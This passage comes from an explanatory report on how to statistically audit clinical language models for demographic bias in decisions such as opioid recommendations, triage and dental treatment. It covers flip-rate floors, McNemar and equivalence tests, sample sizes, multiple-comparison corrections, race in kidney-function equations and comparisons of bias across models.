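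It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if its flip rate is no higher than its floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically why this is wrong. Let p be the probability that the model recommends an opioid for the reference patient in a particular case, and q the probability for the comparison patient. The auditor runs each version once, and the two random draws are independent. The decision flips if the first patient gets the drug and the second does not, or the reverse:

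Expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs for the reference patient disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs for the comparison patient disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is:

Average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

Expected flip rate − average floor = p² − 2pq + q² = (q − p)²

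The true difference between the patients, q − p, adds only its square to the flip rate. Suppose the model recommends an opioid 50% of the time for one group and 60% of the time for the other. The expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%. The two floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. A ten-point disparity in pain treatment thus raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor. Even an auditor who knew the floor exactly would need about 19,600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

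An auditor who measures the floor only for the reference patient may find that the flip rate is no higher than the floor. In this example, the floor for the 50% group is 50%, the same as the flip rate. If the reference group's rate were 60% and the other group's 70%, the flip rate would be 46%, below the reference group's floor of 48%. The auditor should therefore measure the floor for both groups, and separately for each decision.

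The derivation also fails if the two versions share a seed, because their random draws are then not independent. Young and Matthews paired their runs this way, and the effect is visible in one of their models, Ministral 3. Its opioid decision changed in 17.1% of pairs when only the seed changed, 7.6% when only the patient's identity changed, and 18.8% when both changed. The 18.8% rate is the one to compare with the 17.1% floor. Comparing the 7.6% rate with the floor would suggest that a new identity makes the model more consistent.

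### Testing the direction of the flips

The signed difference is much more sensitive than the flip rate, because a ten-point disparity changes it by ten points. McNemar's test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It uses only the cases in which the two patients got different decisions, and checks whether these flips favor one group. If the patient's identity has no effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way.

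Model A in the earlier invented example flipped in 30 of 200 cases. The woman lost the drug in 22 of these and gained it in 8. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the formula for the exact version of the test, which adds up the probabilities of getting 8 or fewer heads in 30 tosses and doubles the total to allow for bias in either direction:

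p-value = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2³⁰ = 2 × 8,656,937 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.016

Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 30 tosses. A model with no bias would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.6% of the time, below the usual cutoff of 5%. Model B's flip rate was also 15%, but its flips split 15 to 15, which gives a p-value of 1. The test distinguishes the two models without an estimate of the floor.

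The exact test is conservative. Fagerland and colleagues calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios, and the rate never exceeded 3.7%, although 5% is allowed. The test therefore misses some real differences that it could detect while staying within the 5% limit. They recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For Model A, this lowers the p-value from 0.016 to 0.011.

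Like the signed difference, McNemar's test can miss opposite biases that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases in which the patient's identity raised the chance of treatment by ten percentage points in half the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the rest. The test detected a difference in only about 5% of the audits. An auditor can find such a pattern by running each case many times for both patient identities and estimating the difference case by case.

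### How many cases an audit needs

The number of cases depends on the smallest disparity that the auditor wants to detect and on how often decisions flip. Zarathu publishes code for a standard formula by Connor (1987). With a 5% cutoff and an 80% chance of detecting the disparity (the test's power), the formula is:

n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)) / δ]²

where δ is the disparity and d is the expected flip rate. For rates of 50% and 60%, δ is 0.1 and d is 0.5, so n = [(1.386 + 0.589) / 0.1]² ≈ 390. The table gives this result and two others.

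| Rate for one group | Rate for the other | Expected flip rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | about 390 |
| 5% | 15% | 18.5% | about 143 |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | about 1,570 |

A ten-point disparity is easier to detect in a rare decision because the model's answer randomly flips less often. Detecting a disparity half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

These figures assume that the auditor makes one comparison, runs each version once with independent draws, and uses cases that all have the same two probabilities. The last assumption is unrealistic because a model will nearly always recommend an opioid for some injuries and almost never for others, so its answers for the two patients in a pair will tend to agree. According to its manual, Stata's *power pairedproportions* command for planning such tests requires the user to specify the correlation between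 paired answers when the flip rates are unknown. With a correlation of 0.5, the first row of the table would need about 198 cases instead of 390. An auditor can estimate the correlation from a pilot, but a very small pilot may be misleading.

The exact test needs more cases than Connor's formula suggests, because the formula is an approximation. In one set of calculations by Fagerland and colleagues, detecting a 25-point difference took 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p test. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits using the exact test and the answer rates of their first model. They raised the chance of each decision by ten points, or by less where it was already close to 100%. Audits with 100 cases detected the shift 44% of the time, and those with 300 cases did so 94% of the time.

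The 390 cases also have to be different from one another. Running 39 vignettes ten times each produces as many pairs, but mostly gives the auditor a more precise measure of how the model treats those 39 patients. The model might behave differently with a condition none of them has.

### Many comparisons

A test with a 5% cutoff can raise a false alarm up to one time in twenty when there is no bias. An audit that covers several identities, decisions and ways of signaling identity involves many tests, so false alarms become likely. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the main part of their pain audit. If none of their models was biased, about 69 comparisons (1,386 × 0.05) could still have raised false alarms.

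Only 25 did, but 69 is a maximum, so this doesn't show that the models were unusually fair. With few cases, a p-value can take only certain values, so many of the tests had a real false alarm rate below 5%. The comparisons also shared a reference patient. If his answers happened to be unusual, several groups would appear to differ from him at once, so false alarms would tend to cluster.

Holm's method is a common way for auditors to correct for the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. When Young and Matthews corrected for the seven identities they had compared, one of their p-values rose from 0.015 to about 0.10.

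The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient: it allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to an average of 5% of the differences it reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a looser cutoff for each successive one. Among 1,386 tests, a result that stands out alone needs a p-value below 0.00004, but if 25 results stand out together, the 25th smallest p-value needs only to be below 0.0009.

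Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on which tests the auditor groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. When Young and Matthews applied Holm's correction separately to each group of seven tests, six differences remained significant, but none did when they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. An auditor should choose the grouping before seeing the results.

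A hospital auditing one model would make far fewer comparisons than this, but it would still need to correct for them. If it compared seven identities with a reference patient and the tests were independent, a fair model would have a 30% chance of failing at least one. But the correction makes real bias harder to detect. With the strictest cutoff that Holm's method applies to seven tests, detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 620 cases instead of 390.

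### Why a non-significant result does not show fairness

A test that finds no significant difference may mean that the model is fair, or only that the audit was too small. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a p-value can never support the assumption of no effect, only count against it, because the calculation takes that assumption as true. He cites evidence that about half of scientific papers mistakenly treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Even a well-designed audit with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing a disparity of the size it was designed to detect, as *Replication of null results* notes.

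Small audits miss much more. When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a ten-point shift, audits with 50 cases detected it 15% of the time, and audits with 16 cases almost never did. Some audits can't produce a statistically significant result at all. If only four decisions flip, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125 even when all four go against the same group. Young and Matthews had the same problem with their own six vignettes, where the smallest possible p-value was 0.031, too large to remain significant after correction for seven identities. They based their main conclusions on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

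If a regulator accepted "no significant difference" as a pass, vendors would have an incentive to test as few cases as possible. To show that any disparity is small, the auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then test whether the results rule it out.

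## Deciding which results count as a pass

A required audit needs a pass mark, and equivalence testing provides one. It reverses the usual burden of proof, so a model fails unless the data show that any difference between groups is small enough. The regulator or hospital first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference it considers too small to matter. The auditor then calculates a confidence interval for the signed difference, giving the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The model passes only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions.

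The interval is usually a 90% one. Equivalence testing combines two one-sided tests, one for a difference too far below zero and one for a difference too far above it, and a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. For n cases, a flip rate d and a signed difference δ, the approximate interval is:

δ ± 1.645 × √[(d − δ²) / n]

The table shows three invented audits of an assistant that recommends for or against a strong painkiller. The flip rate is 20% in all of them.

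| Cases | Woman loses the drug | Woman gains the drug | Signed difference | 90% interval (points) | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −10.4 to +10.4 | Fail | Fail |
| 400 | 46 | 34 | −3 points | −6.7 to +0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 1,600 | 184 | 136 | −3 points | −4.8 to −1.2 | Pass | Pass |

With 400 cases, the model passes with a ten-point margin but fails with a five-point margin. It fails because the audit couldn't rule out a shortfall of more than five points for women. That doesn't show that the model is biased, and the difference isn't significant by McNemar's test. With 1,600 cases, the confidence interval is half as wide, and the model passes at five points too. The difference is now statistically significant, but the audit has shown that it is smaller than five points.

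A vendor no longer benefits from testing few cases. The 50-case audit found no difference, but it fails at both margins because a ten-point gap is still possible. Even for a perfectly fair model with this flip rate, an audit would need about 170 cases to have an 80% chance of passing at the ten-point margin, and about 690 at the five-point margin.

Young and Matthews applied both margins to their pain audit. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid passed at ten points, but only 170 passed at five. Some of the passes mean little, because nine of the 17 configurations offered the reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time. A model that offers an opioid to nearly every patient will pass almost any margin, even if it would treat patient groups differently when the decision is closer.

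### Who has to prove what

Other statistical rules pass a model unless the audit shows a disparity. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a certificate of fairness for any model whose confidence interval contains zero. The 50-case audit in the table would earn one because its interval is very wide, which is also why it fails an equivalence test.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) goes further toward protecting the developer. In one of its examples, the auditor flags a group only when the data show that the disparity exceeds five points. The 400-case audit would raise no flag under this rule, because the true difference could easily be smaller than five points, but the same audit would fail an equivalence test with that margin, because the difference could also be larger.

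Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious error, from screening for early signs of trouble, where missing a disparity is worse than raising extra warnings. Before a hospital starts using a tool, it needs evidence that any disparity is small, which neither approach provides. A regulator could reasonably require the vendor to show equivalence before use, but accept the burden of proving a violation before imposing a fine.

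### Who sets the margin

No statistical method can determine the margin. Tang and colleagues say it depends on the legal, ethical and practical context, which is correct but gives a hospital no number to work with. One way to choose a number is to work out how many patients each possible margin would affect. If a tool recommends a painkiller five percentage points less often for women than for men in the same condition, 50 of every 1,000 women go without a drug that men would get.

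The same five-point margin would be far too wide for a rare decision. A model that recommends intensive care for 5% of patients in the reference group and only 1% in another group could still pass a large audit. The margin has to be much smaller, perhaps one point, which requires a larger audit. With a one-point margin and a flip rate of 4%, the audit would need about 3,400 cases to give a fair model an 80% chance of passing.

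When a model's answer is a number, auditors can base the margin on the smallest change that matters to patients. Young and Matthews allowed a difference of one point on the ten-point pain scale, half of the roughly two-point change that earlier research had found clinically important. They concede that this margin is generous, because the earlier research followed individual patients with chronic pain and did not compare groups. The exact margin made little difference here, since 237 of their 238 differences in pain score also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point.

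Vendors have an interest in wide margins, and so do hospitals that have already decided to buy. Clinicians in the relevant specialty can judge how a missed drug or a delayed scan affects a patient, but patients live with the result. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, written by an expert panel, calls for involving patients and communities throughout an algorithm's life and for stating fairness trade-offs explicitly. A regulator could follow this advice by working with specialists and patients to set a default margin for each type of decision, and publishing it before testing begins. Hospitals could still choose a narrower one.

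### Differences with a medical reason

A margin around zero makes sense only if the right difference is zero. For some decisions it isn't, and the standard equation for kidney function is one example.

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a guide from the US government's kidney research institute, explains that the estimating equations adjust for age and sex because creatinine levels vary between these groups for reasons other than kidney function. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old of the same sex with the same creatinine level therefore get different estimates, as do a man and a woman of the same age. An audit that required identical estimates for these patients would fail the equation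 for making a useful correction.

Sex or age can justify a difference in one decision but not in another, though. Sex is a reason to interpret a creatinine result differently, but it doesn't justify giving a woman with a broken thigh bone a weaker painkiller than a man with the same injury.

### Race and the kidney equation

Until 2021, the recommended equation also adjusted for race. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, so the equation gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function for the same blood result. According to Durham (2025), the adjustment exaggerated Black patients' kidney function for decades and delayed their access to the transplant list.

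*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared old and new equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 14.3% of them Black. The new equations leave out race, and one adds cystatin C, a second substance in the blood. The table gives median errors in ml per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, and the gaps reflect rounding.

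| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, non-Black participants | Gap | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR, Black / non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| Creatinine, without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

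Removing race from the creatinine equation made it less fair by one measure and fairer by another. The gap in typical error between Black patients and other patients more than doubled, while the gap in the share of reasonably accurate estimates almost disappeared. The error for Black patients also changed direction. The old equation made them look healthier than they were, which could delay treatment, and the new one makes them look sicker than they are, which could lead to unnecessary diagnoses of kidney disease.

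Kidney specialists already had a different kind of pass mark, which sets a minimum accuracy for each group but doesn't limit the gap between groups. They consider an equation acceptable for many purposes if 80% to 90% of its estimates fall within 30% of the measured value, and they prefer 90% or more. All three equations are acceptable for both groups, but only the one with cystatin C reaches the preferred level.

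A task force of two US kidney organizations recommended the race-free creatinine equation in 2021. Its final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, gives these reasons: the equation excludes race, its development included diverse participants, every laboratory could adopt it immediately, and its possible harms do not disproportionately affect any one group. The last reason is debatable, given the table. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some experts considered removing race an unscientific concession, while others thought that dividing patients into Black and non-Black had never been scientific.

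Later evidence favors cystatin C more clearly than it favors either side of that dispute. In an English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in White participants, but the researchers found no such difference for equations with cystatin C. But an auditor should look at the intervals. In a meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, the average error of the combined equations was −1.8 in both groups, but the 95% interval for Black participants ran from −6.1 to 2.6, so the equal averages don't rule out a sizable difference.

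In July 2022 the US transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for kidney transplant candidates. More than 21,000 candidates later had their waiting times corrected, gaining an average of 1.7 years, and the policy was followed by 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients*.

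McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the new kidney equation unevenly, and Durham counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. A language model was probably trained on medical texts from before and after the change, so it might apply either equation. An auditor can check by giving it the same creatinine result for a Black and a White patient. Under current US recommendations, any difference in the estimate is an error.

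### Criteria for keeping race as a variable

Removing race from a model can make it less fair. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a 14-member expert panel. Its main example is a model that predicts diabetes in people whose blood sugar is already raised. Among these people, Black patients have about a 35% higher risk than White patients, and a model without race underestimates their risk. If a hospital used that model to choose patients for a prevention program, it would put some lower-risk White patients ahead of higher-risk Black patients.

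The panel's criteria depend on what the prediction is for. When a patient is deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy, an overestimate and an underestimate can both do harm, so accuracy matters most. The panel would allow race in such a model if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and independent of other information the hospital could obtain. When a hospital is rationing a scarce resource such as an organ, every patient wants a high place on the list, and accuracy alone doesn't make the distribution fair, so the panel would allow race only where leaving it out would harm people of color. In either case, developers should explain their reasons and clinicians or hospitals should tell patients.

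Requiring race to add independent information rules out many uses of it. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean, whose developers replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and lost no accuracy. But sometimes the other information is less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a colorectal cancer model in which the quality of recorded family history varied by race. Adding race improved the model's predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group.

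Adding race can also do the opposite. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a model that included race missed more of the Black and Hispanic emergency patients who were later admitted. Clinicians decide whom to admit, so the model may have learned from past undertreatment. Ladin and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of accuracy cannot detect this kind of biased outcome. The algorithm that predicted cost had the same problem.

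These criteria suit models with a list of inputs. A language model has no separate race term for a developer to justify or remove, so the hospital has to apply the criteria to the model's answers. Before the audit, clinicians could write down the direction and size of any difference they expect for each decision. The auditor would center the margin on that difference, or on zero where clinicians expect none. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for retaining race or ancestry and an equity checklist to use before buying a tool.

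### Fairness criteria that conflict

When an auditor moves from matched vignettes to real records, the illness may be more common in some groups than in others. If it is, several reasonable definitions of equal performance cannot all be met at once. An identity from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova shows why.

Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of a group that has the illness. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill:

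PPV = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × FPR]

Solving for the false-positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 60% in both groups. The product of the last two terms is then (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.533 in both groups. If 20% of one group is ill, its false-positive rate is (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.533 = 13.3%. If 10% of the other group is ill, its rate is (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.533 = 5.9%. The table shows the same result for 3,000 patients in each group.

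| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 600 | 300 |
| Ill patients flagged (80%) | 480 | 240 |
| All patients flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 320 of 2,400 (13.3%) | 160 of 2,700 (5.9%) |

A healthy person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group, although the tool is equally sensitive in both groups and its alarms are equally likely to be correct. The developer could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5.9% while keeping sensitivity at 80%, but PPV would then rise to 77% in that group, against 60% in the other. Apart from trivial exceptions such as a tool that never raises a false alarm, sensitivity, false-positive rate and PPV can all be equal across the groups only if prevalence is equal too.

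A rule that requires equality on every measure would therefore reject every realistic tool for such an illness. Allowing a margin doesn't solve the problem either. The 7.4-point gap in false alarms would pass with a ten-point margin but fail with a five-point one, which no tool with this sensitivity and PPV could meet. The regulator has to choose which error matters most for each decision. For a sepsis alert, that is probably a missed case, so the rule should compare sensitivity. For a tool that flags patients as likely to misuse opioids, a false alarm could deny someone pain relief, so the rule should give more weight to the false-positive rate.

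Ladin and colleagues prefer calibration, which means that among patients given a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to have the illness, whatever their group. In their simulation of two million patients, a perfectly calibrated model had a sensitivity of 42% in one group and 78% in the other, only because the illness was more common in the second. Checking calibration avoids wrongly flagging such a model as unfair, but it requires a numerical risk, so an auditor can't use it on an assistant that outputs only a recommendation such as "consider a blood culture".

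### Zero difference, the best model or present practice

A regulator also has to decide what to compare a model's disparity with. The obvious reference point is zero, or the medically expected difference where there is one. This standard is simple, applies equally to every vendor, and reflects the principle that identity should not affect care without a reason. But it can exclude a model that would have improved on the care patients now receive.

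Auditors could also compare the model with the best one available. A kidney equation with a gap of 7.6, for example, is harder to defend once one with a gap of 3.0 exists. The standard also rises as models improve, without new legislation. However, somebody has to test all the competing models on the same cases, and the one with the smallest gap may have come out ahead by chance. It may also be a poor model, since a tool that recommends an opioid for everybody has no gap. And hospitals may not yet be set up to use the better alternative. Inker and colleagues noted in 2021 that cystatin C was not yet widely used, and the kidney task force called for national efforts to make its use more routine.

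The strongest practical argument is for comparing the tool with clinicians' present practice, because patients who don't get the tool still get a human decision. That decision is often unequal. Young and Matthews, in a review of pain research, cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores. In that study, 67% of men and 60% of women received a painkiller, and 56% of men and 45% of women received an opioid. The review also cites a survey in which half of the White medical students and residents believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ. Those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. The evidence on sex is less consistent than the evidence on race.

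A model that offered women opioids nine points less often than men would fail a five-point margin but look better than the 11-point gap among emergency patients. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the men and women in the emergency data may have had different injuries, while a counterfactual audit compares identical cases. A fairer comparison would give the hospital's own clinicians the same vignettes as the model. Even then, clinicians' bias would remain after the tool arrived, and the model's bias could add to it. One model can also repeat the same bias in thousands of consultations, whereas doctors' biases vary.

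The more basic objection is that this standard accepts an injustice because it already exists. A regulator could limit the damage by granting a temporary permit to a model that does better than local clinicians but misses the margin, with a deadline for meeting it. Without that deadline, the disparities in today's care would become the permanent standard for these tools.

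## What studies found when several models were given the same cases

If every language model had the same biases, hospitals could audit one well and know what to expect from the rest. Several research teams have given the same cases to several models, but most tested for gaps between patient groups in each model separately. When they found a significant gap in one model but not in another, they tended to conclude that the models differ. Supporting that conclusion requires testing whether the gap differs significantly between the models.

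Suppose two models judge the same cases. Model A recommends a treatment six percentage points less often for women than for men, and Model B three points less often. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points. Model A's gap is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant (p ≈ 0.016). Model B's is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is not (p ≈ 0.23). To learn whether the models differ from each other, the auditor has to compare the two gaps directly:

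z = (gap A − gap B) / √(SE A² + SE B²) = (6 − 3) / √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3 / 3.54 ≈ 0.85

At the usual 5% cutoff, z has to exceed 1.96. Two equally biased models would produce a difference of three points or more about 40% of the time, so this audit found bias in Model A but did not show that Model A is more biased than Model B.

The formula treats the two estimates as independent. Models that answer the same cases often get the same ones wrong, so it is better to subtract Model B's difference from Model A's case by case and average the results. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 3.54 to 2.5 points and z would rise to 1.2, which is still too small. Comparing models also takes far more data than auditing one. For an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference between these two models, the auditor would need about 11 times as many cases.

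### Dental X-rays: one shared effect and one that differed

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 705 X-rays of the whole mouth. Every X-ray came with the same invented patient, a 42-year-old with private dental insurance and three weeks of discomfort in the back teeth. The researchers varied only the stated race and sex, in ten combinations, and added two control versions with no identity, which produced 25,380 recommendations in total. The models rated how invasive the treatment should be, from 1 (monitoring) to 5 (extraction or surgery), and the prognosis, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (hopeless). They also rated their confidence in the diagnosis from 0 to 100.

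The table shows how each model's ratings for Black patients differed from those for White patients, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column shows the result of the test above, using the published figures for Gemini and Claude.

| Rating | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini against Claude (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasiveness | +0.026 (0.007) | +0.019 (0.013) | +0.016 (0.004) | 1.2 |
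| Prognosis (higher is worse) | −0.011 (0.007) | −0.001 (0.002) | +0.055 (0.007) | 6.7 |
| Confidence | +0.121 (0.033) | +0.205 (0.128) | +0.302 (0.057) | 2.7 |

The effect on invasiveness was significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4's estimate lies between the other two, and no pair of models differs reliably. A simpler explanation is that all three models, not just Gemini and Claude, recommend slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients, and that GPT-5.4's ratings varied too much for the effect to reach significance.

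The models did differ on prognosis. Claude gave Black patients a worse outlook than White patients, and the other two models did not. The difference between Claude and Gemini is far too large to be chance, even after correction for every comparison that the published figures allow. Results also differed by sex, with Claude giving women a better prognosis than men and Gemini giving them a slightly worse one. Both effects were significant and in opposite directions, so no further test is needed to show that the two models differ.

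Saravi and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to demographic cues depends on the individual model. They analyzed each model separately and compared only how often the models' recommendations changed, so their tests don't establish that conclusion. Their figures support the conclusion for prognosis but not for the invasiveness of treatment for Black patients.

These effects are all small. A shift of 0.055 is equivalent to 55 of every 1,000 patients moving one step down the prognosis scale. The researchers had no reference answers for treatment or prognosis, so they could not tell whether any shift made a recommendation worse.

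The audit's two control versions give a hint of the instability floor, although the audit did not repeat identical prompts to measure it. One version listed race and sex as "Not stated", and the other left out both fields. GPT-5.4's invasiveness rating differed between these controls for 78 of the 705 X-rays (11%), while adding an actual race and sex changed it in only 8.2% of comparisons. An auditor who looked only at how often the rating changed could have mistaken an effect of the form's layout for an effect of the patient's race or sex.

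### Emergency triage: flip rates and direction

Young and Matthews (2026) reported much larger numbers in *EQUITRIAGE*, a triage audit published six months before their pain audit. They used records from a Boston emergency department to make 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels. The share of pairs with different levels ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across models, and they concluded that all five models were systematically sensitive to gender.

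That conclusion rested on a threshold of 5%, which the researchers had set in advance as the most that random variation would explain. They measured random variation for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, by running 499 cases twice, and two answers changed (0.4%). They ran this test through a different online service than the one they used in the main audit.

Young and Matthews also ran every case through all five models with the name, age and sex removed and the pronouns made neutral. The two versions of a pair should then have had the same text, so identity could not have caused any remaining flips. The rate of these flips gives a rough floor for each model, and the table shows it beside the main flip rate. The last column is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

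| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with identity removed | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

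Nemotron's flip rate of 43.8% mostly reflects instability, because the model changed its answer even more often when the two cases were the same. DeepSeek and Mistral also flipped about as often without an identity as with one. The comparison is approximate because removing the patient's age makes a case vaguer and may make a model less consistent. Still, only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano clearly flipped more often when the patient's identity changed.

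Ranking the models by the direction of their flips gives a different order. DeepSeek's flip rate was unremarkable, but its flips went against women more than twice as often as against men. In cases of chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini showed a weaker bias in the same direction. Comparing the two models' ratios, using their published confidence intervals, gives a z of about 5.3, so DeepSeek's bias was reliably stronger. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that two models can differ in a bias that matters to patients. It matters because women with heart attacks already wait longer for evaluation than men.

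DeepSeek did worst of the five models on equal treatment, but a check on outcomes would have missed this because it did well on one measure of equal performance. For each urgency level that DeepSeek assigned, Young and Matthews compared the shares of men and women whom the hospital had admitted. The largest gap was 1.3 percentage points, which tied with Gemini's for the smallest of the five models.

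### Exam questions written to provoke errors

*AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of five models on questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam. It used 801 questions and six versions of each, presenting the patient as White, Black, male, female, rich or poor. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps. Its accuracy was 14.9 percentage points higher for White than for Black patients, 10.9 points higher for men than for women and 13.2 points higher for rich than for poor patients. Qwen-Max had the largest gaps, at 29.1, 28.1 and 24.7 points. A later edition, FairMedQA, covered twelve models and found gaps of 3 to 19 points, according to Young and Matthews.

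Each gap in the first edition was highly significant for every model, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the models differed from one another. Their figures allow this test for race. The race gaps for Qwen-Max and GPT-4.1 differ by 14.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. This gives a z of about 6, so by this test these two models did differ.

The gaps probably overstate the bias in ordinary use, because the researchers tested the models on patient backgrounds written to mislead them. One language model wrote a social background for each patient that was meant to provoke bias, and a second added it to the question. A third model, GPT-4o mini, then answered the question. If the background had not changed its answer, the first model could try again, up to twice.

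Some of the backgrounds may also have changed the medical facts. In one question, a man with bladder cancer has lost hearing after chemotherapy, and the model has to say how the drug works. The White version describes a well-informed patient at a leading cancer center. The Black version describes a man at a community clinic whose insurance ruled out certain standard treatments. The correct answer depends on recognizing a standard drug, and the insurance limits are a reason to doubt that he received it. A model that gave a different answer might have been responding to the insurance detail rather than his race. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked all the versions and edited fewer than 100 of 4,806.

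The same two models looked very different on CPV, an earlier, simpler test whose questions changed only the patient's label. The table gives the accuracy gaps that Xiao and colleagues report for both tests.

| Gap in accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, label only (CPV) | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Men and women, provocative background (AMQA) | 16.9 points | 14.1 points |
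| White and Black patients, label only (CPV) | 1.1 points | 4.2 points |
| White and Black patients, provocative background (AMQA) | 20.1 points | 18.7 points |

The size of the gaps depended far more on the test than on the model. GPT-4o had larger gaps than the other model on the simple test but smaller ones on the provocative test, so the ranking reversed. These differences between the models may be due to chance, but either way a hospital would have had little reason to be confident in choosing the "fairer" model from one test alone.

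### Biases that many models share

Other audits support claims about language models as a class. The largest is the nine-model emergency audit mentioned earlier, which found that models recommended invasive procedures and mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Young and Matthews report that Omar and colleagues (2025), who ran it, took half the cases from real patients, gave each case 32 demographic versions and collected more than 1.7 million answers. All three models in the dental study also recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients.

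A hospital can use an average result for nine models to decide what to test for, in this case unnecessary procedures and psychiatric referrals. The average can't show that the model the hospital wants to buy is biased, because an average can include a model with no bias.

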